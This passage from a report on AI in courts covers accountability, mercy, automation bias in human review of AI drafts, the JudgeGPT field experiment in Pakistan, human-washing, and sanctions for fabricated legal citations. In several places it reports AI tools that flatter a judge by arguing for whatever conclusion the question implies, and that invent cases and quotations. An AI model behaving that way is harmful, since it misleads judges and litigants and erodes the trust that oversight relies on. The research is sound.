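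If reciprocity is valuable in itself, as part of how equals should treat one another, then nothing can substitute for it. The argument then applies to any machine that cannot suffer what it imposes, however good the technology becomes. But people who care mainly about results have no particular reason to accept that reciprocity is valuable in itself.

### Someone to answer for the decision

When a judge decides a case, people know whom to criticise. Valvoda and colleagues ask whether responsibility for a machine's decision would lie with the researchers who designed it, the engineers who installed it or the company that provides it. Each could blame the others. Valvoda and colleagues compare the problem with self-driving cars. Manufacturers usually deny responsibility for a crash if the car was only assisting the driver, and accept it if the car was driving itself. The law is least settled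 in between, when the car drives but a person must be ready to take over. A judge who monitors software would be in a position much the same as that person's.

Valvoda and colleagues call the problem inherent because no improvement in the software will settle who is responsible. But judges and jurors today are less accountable than the argument implies. Judges in many countries are largely immune from lawsuits over their rulings. Jurors in England and the United States deliberate in private and normally give no reasons. The table compares judges and jurors with a courtroom machine that the legislature had tried to make accountable.

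| | Judge | Jury | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives public reasons | Usually | No | Could do so for every ruling |
| Pays for a wrong ruling | Rarely | No | The state or the supplier could, if the law required it |
| Loses the position over wrong rulings | Rarely | Serves for one trial | The court could withdraw the software |
| Can decide the same case again with one detail changed | Not reliably | No | Yes |

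Juries are also a problem for the argument about reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls them the only objection that may still need an answer. He suggests a few possible answers, such as that jurors only find facts, which do not call for normative reasons, or that it is enough for each juror to have reasons even though the verdict gives none. He is not sure that any of these works, and accepts that he may have to limit his argument to trials without a jury. It would still cover nearly all cases, since by Volokh's figures fewer than 0.6% of civil filings and 3% of criminal filings in the American states with data lead to a jury trial. But jury trials include some of the most serious cases, where people might most want the argument to apply.

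A legislature could supply most of what we now call accountability by naming an official who must answer for the system, requiring the state to compensate people for errors, and guaranteeing an appeal. But it could not supply a person who had considered the particular case and would answer for the ruling. A minister who approves software that decides 100,000 cases has considered none of them. Few people would mind this for a parking fine, but it is more disturbing that a man could go to prison for life without anyone having decided that he should. No advance in technology would remove this objection. However, jurors only partly meet the standard of considering a case and answering for the ruling, since they share a verdict among twelve and never have to defend it.

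### Mercy

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, describe mercy as central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. They connect this to their earlier argument by saying that reversible roles make mercy easier, presumably because a judge who can imagine being the defendant is more willing to be lenient. But this doesn't show that mercy is impossible without reversible roles. To show that a machine could never be merciful, they would need a stronger claim, for instance that leniency counts as mercy only when it comes from someone who might have been in the offender's place.

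The history of mercy counts against the claim that only someone who could also face judgment can show it. Seneca, whom Henderson and Brennan-Marquez discuss, defined mercy as a superior's leniency towards an inferior in fixing punishment. He was writing for the emperor Nero, who did not expect to be tried himself. Monarchs who granted pardons were also above the courts.

Mercy differs from what Aristotle called equity, which means correcting a general rule in a case that its makers did not foresee. A court that extends a deadline for a claimant in a coma is doing equity. Such a case arguably has a right answer, so a perfectly accurate machine would find it. Sympathetic details did not affect GPT-4o's decisions, but that result concerns one model and does not show that software must be rigid. In a case for mercy, the offender deserves the full punishment and has no right to anything less.

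Volokh replies that we should want merciful judgments and need not care whether the judge is merciful. The evaluators in his test could score opinions for compassion as well as legal quality. Some evidence suggests that software can learn leniency from people. Ebrahimi Afrouzi describes research by Balagopalan and colleagues on training models to moderate content. People are less likely to say that a post breaks a rule against hate speech than to describe it as hate speech. A model trained on their descriptions therefore flags too many posts, while a model trained on their judgments about the rule comes closer to matching their restraint.

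A machine that reduced the sentence of every offender who had nursed a dying parent would turn mercy into a rule. Later offenders who had done the same could demand the reduction, and others might lie to get it. People value mercy partly because nobody has to grant it, and that would be lost. But the rule would help offenders whom a tired or hostile judge would have ignored, because they could insist on the reduction.

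Discretion also lets in prejudice. Volokh's list of possible biases includes race, class, good looks, friendship with a lawyer in the case and the hope of promotion. The strip-search experiment suggests that sympathy for the person bringing the case can sway judges too. Judges may also show more mercy to defendants who remind them of a relative. A court can test a machine for racial bias by running the same case twice and changing only the defendant's race, but this does not work well on a judge, who remembers the first case.

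This reply is a strong argument against letting individual judges show mercy without review, but a weaker one against human mercy itself. A country could let a machine set sentences by consistent rules and leave pardons to people, who would have to grant them openly. Favouritism might then move to the pardons, but it would be easier to see there.

### A parking fine, a custody dispute and a life sentence

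A case about a hidden parking sign is unlikely to change the law. If the machine gets it wrong, the authority can refund the money and apologise, and an official can cancel the fine of a driver who stopped to help at an accident. The argument from reciprocity gives drivers little reason to object to an automated decision in a dispute over €60.

However, Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument applies even when little is at stake. He allows traffic lights and breathalysers, because the law makes the demand ("stop when the light is red") and the device only supplies a fact. But he objects to payment orders that judges copy from software, so he would presumably also object to a machine that decides whether the sign was visible enough. The legislature could respond by making a fine due whenever the software classifies the sign as visible. This would change the wording of the statute but not the software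 or the result. Either the exception for traffic lights is too broad, or the driver had little to object to in the first place.

In the custody dispute, it is hard to know what a perfectly accurate machine would do. Courts commonly ask what would be best for the child, but two excellent judges might send the same girl to different homes, and nobody can observe the life she would have had in the other one. A panel of retired judges might find a good opinion for either parent persuasive. The parents may also disagree about religion or schooling in ways that evidence cannot resolve. The argument that a fair process helps make the outcome right is strongest here, and it gives the losing parent a reason to want someone who will listen and weigh what they say. A machine that truly responded to reasons might satisfy part of that demand.

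Mercy has almost no place in the custody case, because leniency towards one parent comes at the expense of the other or of the child. The same is true of most civil disputes. If a judge favours the homeowner with the uneven tiles out of pity, for example, the builder has to pay for it.

The arguments from reciprocity, personal responsibility and mercy all apply with full force to the life sentence, and none of them depends on the limits of present technology. But insisting on a human judge could also do the most harm here. The thought experiment obscures this harm by comparing the machine with the best judge, when most defendants get an ordinary one. Suppose that, of every 100 convicted murderers, ordinary judges wrongly give life sentences to five and the machine to one. Requiring a human judge would then lead to four more wrongful life sentences for every 100 murderers.

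Henderson and Brennan-Marquez accept drawbacks of this kind and would keep some decisions in human hands even if machines became better in every utilitarian sense. Some defendants might prefer a machine's lower risk of a wrongful life sentence, while others might accept a higher risk to face a person who could pity them. Volokh suggests that people who value juries might let criminal defendants insist on human jurors. A court could offer the same choice at sentencing, so that defendants decide whether a human judge is worth the added risk.

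## Does a human who reviews the machine make the difference?

Courts and lawmakers usually hold that AI may assist a judge but not replace one, and many judges already work this way. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that more than 60% of the 112 US federal judges who answered a survey in late 2025 had used generative AI in their work, though fewer than a quarter used it daily or weekly. The researchers had approached 502 judges, so the true share could be quite different.

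Human review is meant to keep the benefits of software while leaving a person who can show mercy and answer for the ruling. That works only if the judge's review can change the result. If the judge signs whatever the software drafts, the machine has in effect decided the case.

### Why people want a human in the loop

*Human oversight*, or keeping a "human in the loop", means that a person can check, change or reject a system's output. Supporters give technological, legal and psychological reasons for it.

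The technological reason is that software can malfunction, hackers can manipulate it, and even a program that works as designed may do something nobody expected. A judge would surely notice a draft that awarded the builder €42,000 on a €5,000 invoice, but would find it much harder to spot an award of €4,200 when the evidence supports only €3,600. People also tend to assume that a machine makes the kinds of mistakes a person would make. Courts are especially tempted to automate work that people do badly, such as comparing figures across hundreds of pages, and people are also bad at checking that work.

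The legal reason for human review is partly that a court acts for the state, which appoints particular people to decide cases in its name. On this view, a ruling that no judge has made is not a judicial decision, and several laws on human oversight reflect this idea. Someone must also be liable for mistakes, and the law does not treat software as capable of liability. But a judge can meet the formal requirement by signing a draft without reading it. Human review can also protect the developer, who can say that the judge approved the output. The judge may then take the blame for errors he or she had no realistic chance of finding.

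Human oversight has psychological appeal because people feel more comfortable when a person is involved and want to know whom to blame. An assisted judge also looks like a sensible compromise between an overworked traditional court and a robot, and shoppers who see three versions of a product often buy the middle one. However, the middle option could be worse than either of the others. A legislature that let software decide cases alone would probably demand strict testing first. If it expects judges to catch the mistakes, it may accept weaker software, and if the judges then defer to that software, the parties get an automated decision without the strict testing.

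### Automation bias and anchoring

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms from research on aviation and monitoring tasks. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on its advice when it is wrong. They may do this because they like mental shortcuts or because they think the machine's judgment is better than their own. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the design of the interface and whether the person has to answer for the result.

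*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first number or suggestion one sees. Suppose a judge working alone would have awarded the builder €3,600. Given a machine's draft for €4,200, the judge looks at the photographs of the tiles and reduces the award to €4,000. The file would show that the judge read the evidence and corrected the machine, but the homeowner still pays €400 more because of the draft. A figure from a law clerk could have had the same effect, since anchoring does not require any special trust in machines.

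Judges are susceptible to anchoring. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible Judgments* cites a study of 167 US federal magistrate judges in which researchers from Cornell and Vanderbilt found that anchoring and the framing of a question could lead to errors. That study did not test AI advice, and the closest evidence on AI comes from medicine. In an experiment with pathologists, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that the AI's estimate influenced their final judgments more when they were short of time. More experienced participants relied on it less, although this could also mean ignoring correct advice. A pathologist's task differs from a judge's, but the court staff who review default judgments in Los Angeles are also short of time.

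A judge can also bias the machine. Schlegel, in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, warns fellow judges that generative AI will often argue for whatever conclusion the question implies. If a judge asks why the builder should win, the answer will probably be a good case for the builder. The judge may take this as independent support, even though it partly reflects how the question was worded. This resembles the sycophancy that Suttle and Lillis measured.

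Judges do not always defer, however. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, partly because judges often override them. Draft judgments may not meet the same resistance, because a judge who rejects one has to write another, while ignoring a risk score takes no extra work.

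### When review adds errors

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake: passing a bad draft and spoiling a good one. Suppose software drafts 1,000 judgments, of which 50 are wrong. The reviewing judge catches and corrects 20 of the 50. The judge also changes 19 of the 950 correct drafts for the worse, perhaps because a witness seemed shifty or the draft cited an unfamiliar rule. The number of wrong judgments is now

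50 − 20 + 19 = 49

At ten minutes a draft, the judge has spent about 167 hours to reduce the number of errors by one. If a court reported only the 20 corrections, the review would look like a success.

More generally, let e be the share of drafts that are wrong, c the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of right drafts that the reviewer spoils. The share that is wrong after review is

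e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s

Here e is 0.05, c is 0.4 and s is 0.02, which gives 0.049. The table shows how the same reviewer would do with better and worse software.

| Wrong drafts per 1,000 | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 16 | 136 |
| 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 26 |

The reviewer is very useful when the software is poor but does harm when it is good, even though they are equally careful in both cases. If only 10 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, a reviewer who catches 40% of them fixes four, so review reduces errors only if the reviewer spoils fewer than four of the 990 correct drafts, or about one in 250. An argument for human review that rests only on catching mistakes therefore gets weaker as software improves, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson expected.

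These numbers are invented, and the count gives every error equal weight. If the 20 corrected drafts would have sent innocent people to prison and the 19 spoiled ones awarded somebody €50 too little, the review was well worth 167 hours. A court could also limit the damage by allowing changes in only one direction, such as reducing a sentence but not increasing it. A reviewer may also do much better than this one, as in Dane County, where the judge's departures from the bail tool's recommendations spared people needless cash bail.

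The example does show that, to find out whether the review helps, researchers must compare the assisted judge with the tool alone as well as with the unassisted judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than people do, and what happens when people decide with its help. A good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the next. Researchers usually approach the last question by comparing judges who have the tool with judges who don't. Suppose judges working alone would have got 100 of the 1,000 cases wrong, and assisted judges get only 49 wrong. That is a large improvement, but the software would have got 50 wrong by itself, so adding the judge's review reduced the total by only one error.

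### A task that people can check

The Stanford study of default judgments in debt cases compared law students working alone, the Default Assistant alone, and students using the assistant. The table shows their accuracy on each of the seven legal requirements.

| Requirement | Student alone | Tool alone | Student with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim within the time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
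| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Sum requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Most of the improvement came from the tool. The students raised the tool's results by between one and three percentage points on six requirements and lowered them by about two on the seventh. Worledge and colleagues note that the advantage over the tool alone was not statistically significant, though they think students and the tool may make different mistakes and so correct each other. The students rejected most of the tool's wrong recommendations. But on every kind of requirement where the tool made mistakes, they showed some tendency to accept wrong advice in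 cases that students without the tool had got right.

Assistance can also change who is harmed by errors without much changing overall accuracy. On the last requirement, assisted students were hardly more accurate than unassisted ones, but they caught 17 of the 18 requests for too much money, compared with 11, and wrongly rejected a few more valid requests. Debtors would welcome this change, because a company whose valid request is rejected can correct its papers and ask again, while a debtor who never answered the claim is unlikely to notice that the court has ordered too large a payment.

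The task suits human review because the questions are narrow and the evidence is in the file. A reviewer can check a highlighted sentence containing the date of the last payment in seconds, which is much faster than searching 55 pages for it. But a reviewer couldn't settle whether the builder worked with "reasonable care" by checking any one sentence. Worledge and colleagues also preferred quotations because earlier experiments had found that explanations of a model's reasoning can make people more likely to accept wrong answers, while evidence they can check tends to make them less likely to. The tool's narrow questions may also leave less room for prejudice. When the team replaced defendants' names with others suggesting a different race or gender, the tool's average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

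The defective judgments in Los Angeles show that human review can fail even when no software is involved. The court had refused none of the 92 requests in the team's random sample. A tool that only drew attention to defects could make human review more thorough than it is now. The students used the tool for a single session, so it is unknown whether it would have this effect over months of routine work. With longer use, they might have come to trust it too much or too little. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, mentions plans for a year-long study in the court.

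### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to form a view. The Stanford annotators took 14 minutes to check a debt case properly, so a clerk with four minutes must skip something, most obviously whatever the software has marked as satisfactory. If a court introduces drafting software and then doubles each judge's caseload because the drafts save time, it takes away the time judges need to catch the software's mistakes.

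The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the software. A judge who reads only the machine's summary of the evidence can check whether the draft follows from the summary, but not whether the summary left out the homeowner's best photograph. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges may have information a risk tool lacks, such as whether the defendant has expressed remorse, but that irrelevant cues such as demeanour or their own tiredness can also affect them. Extra information therefore helps only if it is relevant to the decision. A court could reduce anchoring by having judges write down a provisional view before they see the draft, though this would use up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

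Judges must be able to reject a machine's draft in practice as well as formally. If they must justify rejecting a draft but not accepting one, busy judges will accept more drafts. They will also accept more if the court publishes how many cases each judge closes. Requiring reasons only for changes does discourage judges from spoiling good drafts on a whim. A court could ask for a short reason whether the judge accepts or rejects the draft.

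Finally, reviewers need feedback, because they can't learn which drafts to distrust without finding out which ones were wrong. Judges get little feedback, since an appeal court corrects only some errors of law, often years later, and a judge who believed the wrong witness will usually never know. Pilots and doctors can also lose skills that they leave to machines, and after ten years of reviewing drafts, a judge may no longer be able to tell how a judgment should have gone. Research on monitoring suggests that people become less alert when a system is nearly always right, so a judge may miss the rare bad draft.

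These conditions are demanding, and some legal scholars would rather divide the work than have judges supervise machines. The court would leave judging to judges and give the software whole tasks that never needed a judge, such as sending documents, transcribing hearings and removing names from published judgments. It would test the software on each task. Where the two kinds of work are hard to separate, as when software summarises the evidence or drafts the reasons, the court would have to decide openly whether the judge or the software should do the task, and might conclude that it should not use AI for it at all.

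This would make responsibility clearer, but the boundary is hard to draw. Leaving the word "not" out of a transcript can change the outcome of a case, so someone still has to check it. The proposal would also seem to rule out the Default Assistant, because its recommendations are closely tied to the decision-maker's own work, even though students did better with it. It seems more useful to ask how easily the judge can check the output than whether the work is shared.

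### An experiment with 1,559 judges

Pakistan has 2.26 million pending cases and fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the EU. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, report on the first large field experiment with generative AI in a national court system. They worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge asks a question, the software searches 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes and passes the ten best-matching passages to the model. Footnotes in the answer open the passages so the judge can check them.

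The 1,559 judges who took part were volunteers and made up about half of the country's trial judges. The team randomly assigned them to three groups. The last two columns show how much more each group used the tool than the control group, which had no access to it.

| Group | Judges | Training | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT with targeted training | 1,197 | How to use the tool in court work | 56 | 212 |
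| JudgeGPT with general training | 180 | Course on technology and law | 10 | 25 |
| Control | 182 | Course on technology and law | – | – |

The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening sessions. It covered the limits of LLMs, including bias and invented citations, and judges practised research, summarising and drafting while checking the answers against the sources. The course changed both how much judges used the tool and what they used it for. Compared with judges who had only the general course, they more often asked it to improve or summarise a text and less often asked open legal questions, which the course had warned were especially likely to produce invented answers.

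Court statistics were available only for whole districts, so the team could not count each judge's cases. They calculated the share of each district's judges in the first class of 487, which trained in spring 2024, and compared how many cases districts resolved before and after the training. In the median district, about 20% of judges had been in that class, which corresponded to 1,848 more resolved cases a year than having none, or 6.3% of the average district's total. The judges did not report longer hours or heavier workloads. Valuing the extra cases at what it would cost to pay more judges, the researchers estimate net savings of $38.50 for every dollar spent on the tool, or about $11.80 if the cost per user were roughly three times as high.

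The 6.3% figure implies a very large effect on each trained judge. If a fifth of the judges raised the whole district's output by 6.3%, each must have resolved nearly a third more cases. Telkom University's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports the researchers' estimate of 38.5 extra cases a month, compared with the 115 that the average judge in the study had been deciding. Yet judges with targeted training each sent only about 212 prompts over some 40 weeks, or five a week. That would mean nearly two extra resolved cases for every prompt, which is hard to believe. Perhaps the course improved how judges organised their work, or encouraged them to use other AI tools. Or the tool may explain only part of the difference between districts. Volunteers were randomly chosen to train first, but a district's share of trained judges probably also depended on how many had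 volunteered, and districts with keen judges may have been improving anyway. The team found no sign of such a trend in the figures for earlier years.

The district figures also do not separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the training, because the two groups that took the general course started it in 2025, after the period the court statistics cover. The evidence that training matters therefore comes from how much judges used JudgeGPT and what they thought of it. That evidence is strong on use, but it does not show that judges with the tool and no targeted training would have resolved fewer cases.

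### What appeals and good prose leave out

Judges could resolve more cases by deciding them carelessly, so the team looked at appeals. A district with the median share of trained judges had about 0.15 fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases than one with no trained judges, a fall of less than 1%. This is statistically hard to distinguish from no change, but it is evidence against a large rise in decisions that litigants were willing and able to challenge.

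It is much weaker evidence of whether the decisions were correct. Litigants appeal if an appeal seems affordable and likely to succeed, and plenty of wrong decisions stand because the loser is poor or exhausted, or doesn't know that the judge made a mistake. AI could reduce appeals without improving any rulings, because a wrong decision with polished reasons looks harder to overturn. The figures cover only appeals within the trial-court system, and it will take years to find out whether Pakistan's High Courts reverse more of these judgments. A low appeal rate would give no reassurance in the Los Angeles debt cases, because the losers had not even answered the claim.

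The researchers also examined about 4,000 opinions that judges had submitted as part of their courses. The trained judges' later opinions contained more text that a detection program classified as AI-generated, but length, readability and the number of legal arguments hardly changed. An LLM compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the course, without being told which was which. It chose the later one in about 59% of pairs for judges with targeted training, compared with 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who assessed a sample of 90 pairs agreed with the LLM 70.6% of the time and with each other 73.0%.

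This is reasonable but imperfect evidence that the writing got no worse. The judges may have chosen which opinions to submit, and an LLM may rate prose more highly when another LLM helped write it. More basically, an evaluator who sees only the opinion has to trust the judge's account of the evidence. An opinion can be clear and well argued even if the judge believed the wrong witness or left out a decisive document. To test whether the decisions were correct, experts would have to go back to the case files, as the Stanford team did with the debt cases. The Australian law professor John Zeleznikow said in the article Telkom University republished that the project had clearly helped judges handle more cases, but that its effect on the quality of justice was less clear.

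The chat logs give some idea of how much control the judges kept. In nearly 60% of prompts, the judge asked for information, such as an explanation of a procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided what the text should say and wanted help writing it. In another fifth, the judge asked the tool to do the central work of judging, by assessing the right decision, supplying the reasoning or writing an opinion with little guidance. According to Telkom University, training reduced this kind of delegation. These are shares of prompts, not of cases, and a judge might ask for a suggested decision and then reject it. Pakistan's Supreme Court had told judges to verify the tool's references and keep human oversight, but the experiment did not measure how often they found an error, and the study does not report how often JudgeGPT invented something. Judges with AI and training may well clear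 more cases, but we don't know how many mistakes their review prevented.

### Human-washing

People care whether a court's procedure is fair as well as whether they win. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found a "human-AI fairness gap", in which people see decisions by machines as less fair than decisions by human judges. Giving the parties a hearing narrowed the gap, and so did making the machine's decision easier to understand.

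In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) then tested whether a human reviewer would close the gap, using two experiments with a total sample of 7,651. Participants read about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who looked at an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. They again rated the algorithm as less fair than the human, but overall the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the recommendation, even with minimal scrutiny. Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025) describes an earlier version of the research, with more than 4,800 observations, in which some participants read about a thorough review and others about a brief one.

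The reviewer closed the gap between human and machine completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. This may be because people who have less confidence in human judges find a judge's involvement less reassuring, but that is a guess. This explanation would fit the earlier version, where the original gap was smaller among Black participants than among white ones.

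Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues say these results point to a danger of *human-washing*, their term for using nominal human review to make a flawed automated process look legitimate. If people cannot tell a real review from an empty one, or do not care, a court has little reason to provide a real one. Reviewing 30,000 default requests a year in Los Angeles would take 500 hours at one minute each, and 7,000 hours at the Stanford annotators' pace of 14 minutes. A court that chose the one-minute review would save 6,500 hours of staff time and might lose no public trust. No one would need to intend to deceive, since officials could sincerely say that a human checks every case.

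A brief review that reassures people isn't necessarily bad. Litigants who think a procedure was fair may find it easier to accept losing, and if the software is accurate, their trust is well placed. But a brief review would reassure them just as much if the software were poor. The participants were also judging a description of somebody else's case. A homeowner who has lost €4,200 and then learns that the judge spent one minute on the file might feel differently. In at least one other experiment, people did rate decisions with more human involvement as fairer.

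A court could make human-washing harder by publishing how long judges spend on each draft and how often they change one. But a low rate of changes could mean either that the judges are inattentive or that the software is excellent. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, has proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing and publish evidence that the planned human oversight works. A court could collect such evidence by mixing drafts with known errors into its judges' ordinary work and removing those drafts before they reach the parties. If the judges missed 30 of 50 planted errors, the court could no longer claim that a human will catch the machine's mistakes.

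## What judges, lawyers and their regulators must check

A specific person must be responsible for catching a machine's mistakes. *Professional oversight* means duties that come with a role, such as lawyer or judge, and can be enforced with sanctions. If the builder's lawyer uses AI to write the claim and the judge uses it to draft the ruling, five groups of people have something to check.

| Who | What they should check | When | What can follow if they don't |
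|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | That every case, statute and quotation is real and supports the point | Before filing or advising | Costs order, referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings |
| Judge | That the evidence and the law support the ruling | Before signing | Reversal on appeal, sometimes discipline |
| Court that buys the tool | Accuracy on its own cases, confidentiality, records of use | Before buying and after each update | Usually no formal sanction |
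| Regulator or conduct body | Whether the lawyer or judge met the duties of the role | Mostly after a complaint or referral | Criticism from courts or legislators |
| Appeal court | The errors that the losing side raises | After the ruling | A further appeal, if there is one |

Lawyers face the harshest sanctions in the table, although the judge makes the decision.

### Fabricated citations

A *fabricated citation* is an AI tool's reference to a case or quotation that does not exist. LLMs write by predicting likely next words, and a realistic case name is likely in a legal argument whether or not the case exists. Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up.

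Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has since built a database of such incidents. It held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported the latest count, 2,334, on 23 November 2026.

The count leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, plus a few judicial decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The count also doesn't show what share of filings contain fakes. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many, all things considered.

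The number of cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools. Part of it may not be real, because cases can take months to reach the database. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, 944 of its cases date from before 2026, yet it held only 690 in mid-December 2025. Late additions probably explain much of the difference, and the counts for recent quarters may grow in the same way.

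Fake cases are also the easiest AI mistake to find, since anyone can look up whether a case exists. Hicks places them at one end of a range, with arguments that subtly hurt the client at the other. In an English housing claim, for instance, a barrister misdescribed a real statute, writing that it "requires" a council to house someone awaiting a review when it says only that the council "may" do so. A program that checks whether citations exist would not catch this error.

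Most of the recorded cases involve people representing themselves, who have no law licence to lose. A court can still reject their claims or make them pay costs, but a homeowner who asks a chatbot for help in a dispute with a builder may not know that it invents cases. The builder's lawyer and the judge then have to do the checking. One US federal judge, who handles between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time, admitted that they would probably miss a lawyer's fake citation unless the other side pointed it out.

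Lawyers keep making the mistake too. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, compiled by a barrister (Lee, 2026), had listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases in Britain by October 2026. In November, the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The precedent came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, according to the newspaper's report, which is quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Someone who reads such an answer may not think of it as using AI.

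Checking for invented law will not catch every misuse of AI. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). In one, which involved no invented law, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for the most tear-jerking victim statement it could write, to get the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal upheld the four-year sentence but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way.

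### The lawyer who files

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main US lawyers' organisation, addressed generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. According to a summary by the software vendor Vaquill, the opinion applies existing duties of competence, confidentiality, communication, candour, supervision and fair billing. It creates no special rule about invented cases.

Competence requires the builder's lawyer to know that a chatbot can invent a case. Confidentiality requires keeping the builder's private messages out of a tool that might expose them. Candour requires telling the court nothing false, and the lawyer is responsible for the filing no matter who or what wrote it. Briefpoint, another vendor, explains that the duty of supervision requires a firm's managers to set clear AI policies and train their staff. Lawyers also may not bill for more time than they spent, so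 if a claim took one hour with AI, the lawyer cannot charge the builder for the five hours it used to take.

The ABA cannot itself discipline lawyers. State courts and bar authorities do that under their own versions of the rules.

English judges set out similar duties after the housing claim mentioned above, which also cited five cases that did not exist. The solicitors called these "cosmetic errors". New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that the first judge could not establish that AI was to blame, but referred the legal team to their regulators and ordered them to pay wasted costs. A *wasted costs order* makes lawyers pay costs caused by their own misconduct or carelessness.

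Two High Court judges considered two cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). They held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the government's database of legislation or the official law reports, before using them to advise a client or address a court. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research. The judges compared this to relying on a trainee's work or an internet search, so a prosecutor who finds a case online has the same duty to check it.

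The judges also listed what a court can do when a lawyer fails to check:

- It can criticise the lawyer publicly, although this alone will seldom be enough.
- It can make the lawyer pay wasted costs or strike out the case.
- It can refer the lawyer to a regulator, which will usually be appropriate for false citations.
- It can start contempt proceedings, with up to two years in prison, if the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true.
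- In the worst cases, it can refer the lawyer to the police for perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life.

Carelessness is not enough for contempt. The court also considers whether the lawyer gave a prompt and truthful explanation, and how much time and money the other side lost. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that neither lawyer in these cases faced contempt proceedings.

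The Bar Council, which represents barristers, and the regulators of barristers and solicitors had all published warnings by January 2024, but the High Court judges wanted more than further guidance. They told regulators, heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to make sure that every lawyer understands and follows the rules. In future cases, courts can ask what those leaders did. This seems sensible, because penalizing one junior barrister does little to change an office where nobody has time to check.

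All these duties apply whether or not AI caused the error. Duties that covered only AI errors would give lawyers a reason to hide their use of AI. In December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief whose author denied using generative AI to write that part. The court did not need to settle where the cases came from before it removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026).

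In June 2025, the English judges wrote that free chatbots were "not capable of conducting reliable legal research". Models have improved a great deal since, but checking still matters when errors are rare. If a tool invents one citation in 200, a brief with 20 citations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one fake (1 − 0.995²⁰). After filing nine briefs with no fakes, a lawyer may have stopped checking.

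### The judge who signs

Judges in England and Wales received guidance on AI in December 2023, which was updated in April 2025. According to the High Court, the guidance tells judges not to enter information into a public AI tool unless it is already public, and to check the tool's output before relying on it. It describes AI as a poor way to find new information that the judge cannot verify, but says it may be useful for reminding judges of material they would recognise as correct.

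In February 2025, a group of US judges and a computer scientist published guidelines requiring that any use of AI strengthen the "independence, integrity and impartiality of the judiciary", as quoted in ABA Journal's *Judged by an Algorithm*. This principle doesn't specify which parts of a draft ruling a judge should check.

The survey of US federal judges mentioned earlier shows that judges have turned such principles into rules unevenly. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61.6% of the 112 judges who replied had used AI in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%. Only two judges said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, and two said they used it to make decisions.

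The researchers also asked about the rules for law clerks and other staff.

| Policy on AI in the judge's chambers | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Permitted and encouraged | 7.4% |
| Permitted | 25.9% |
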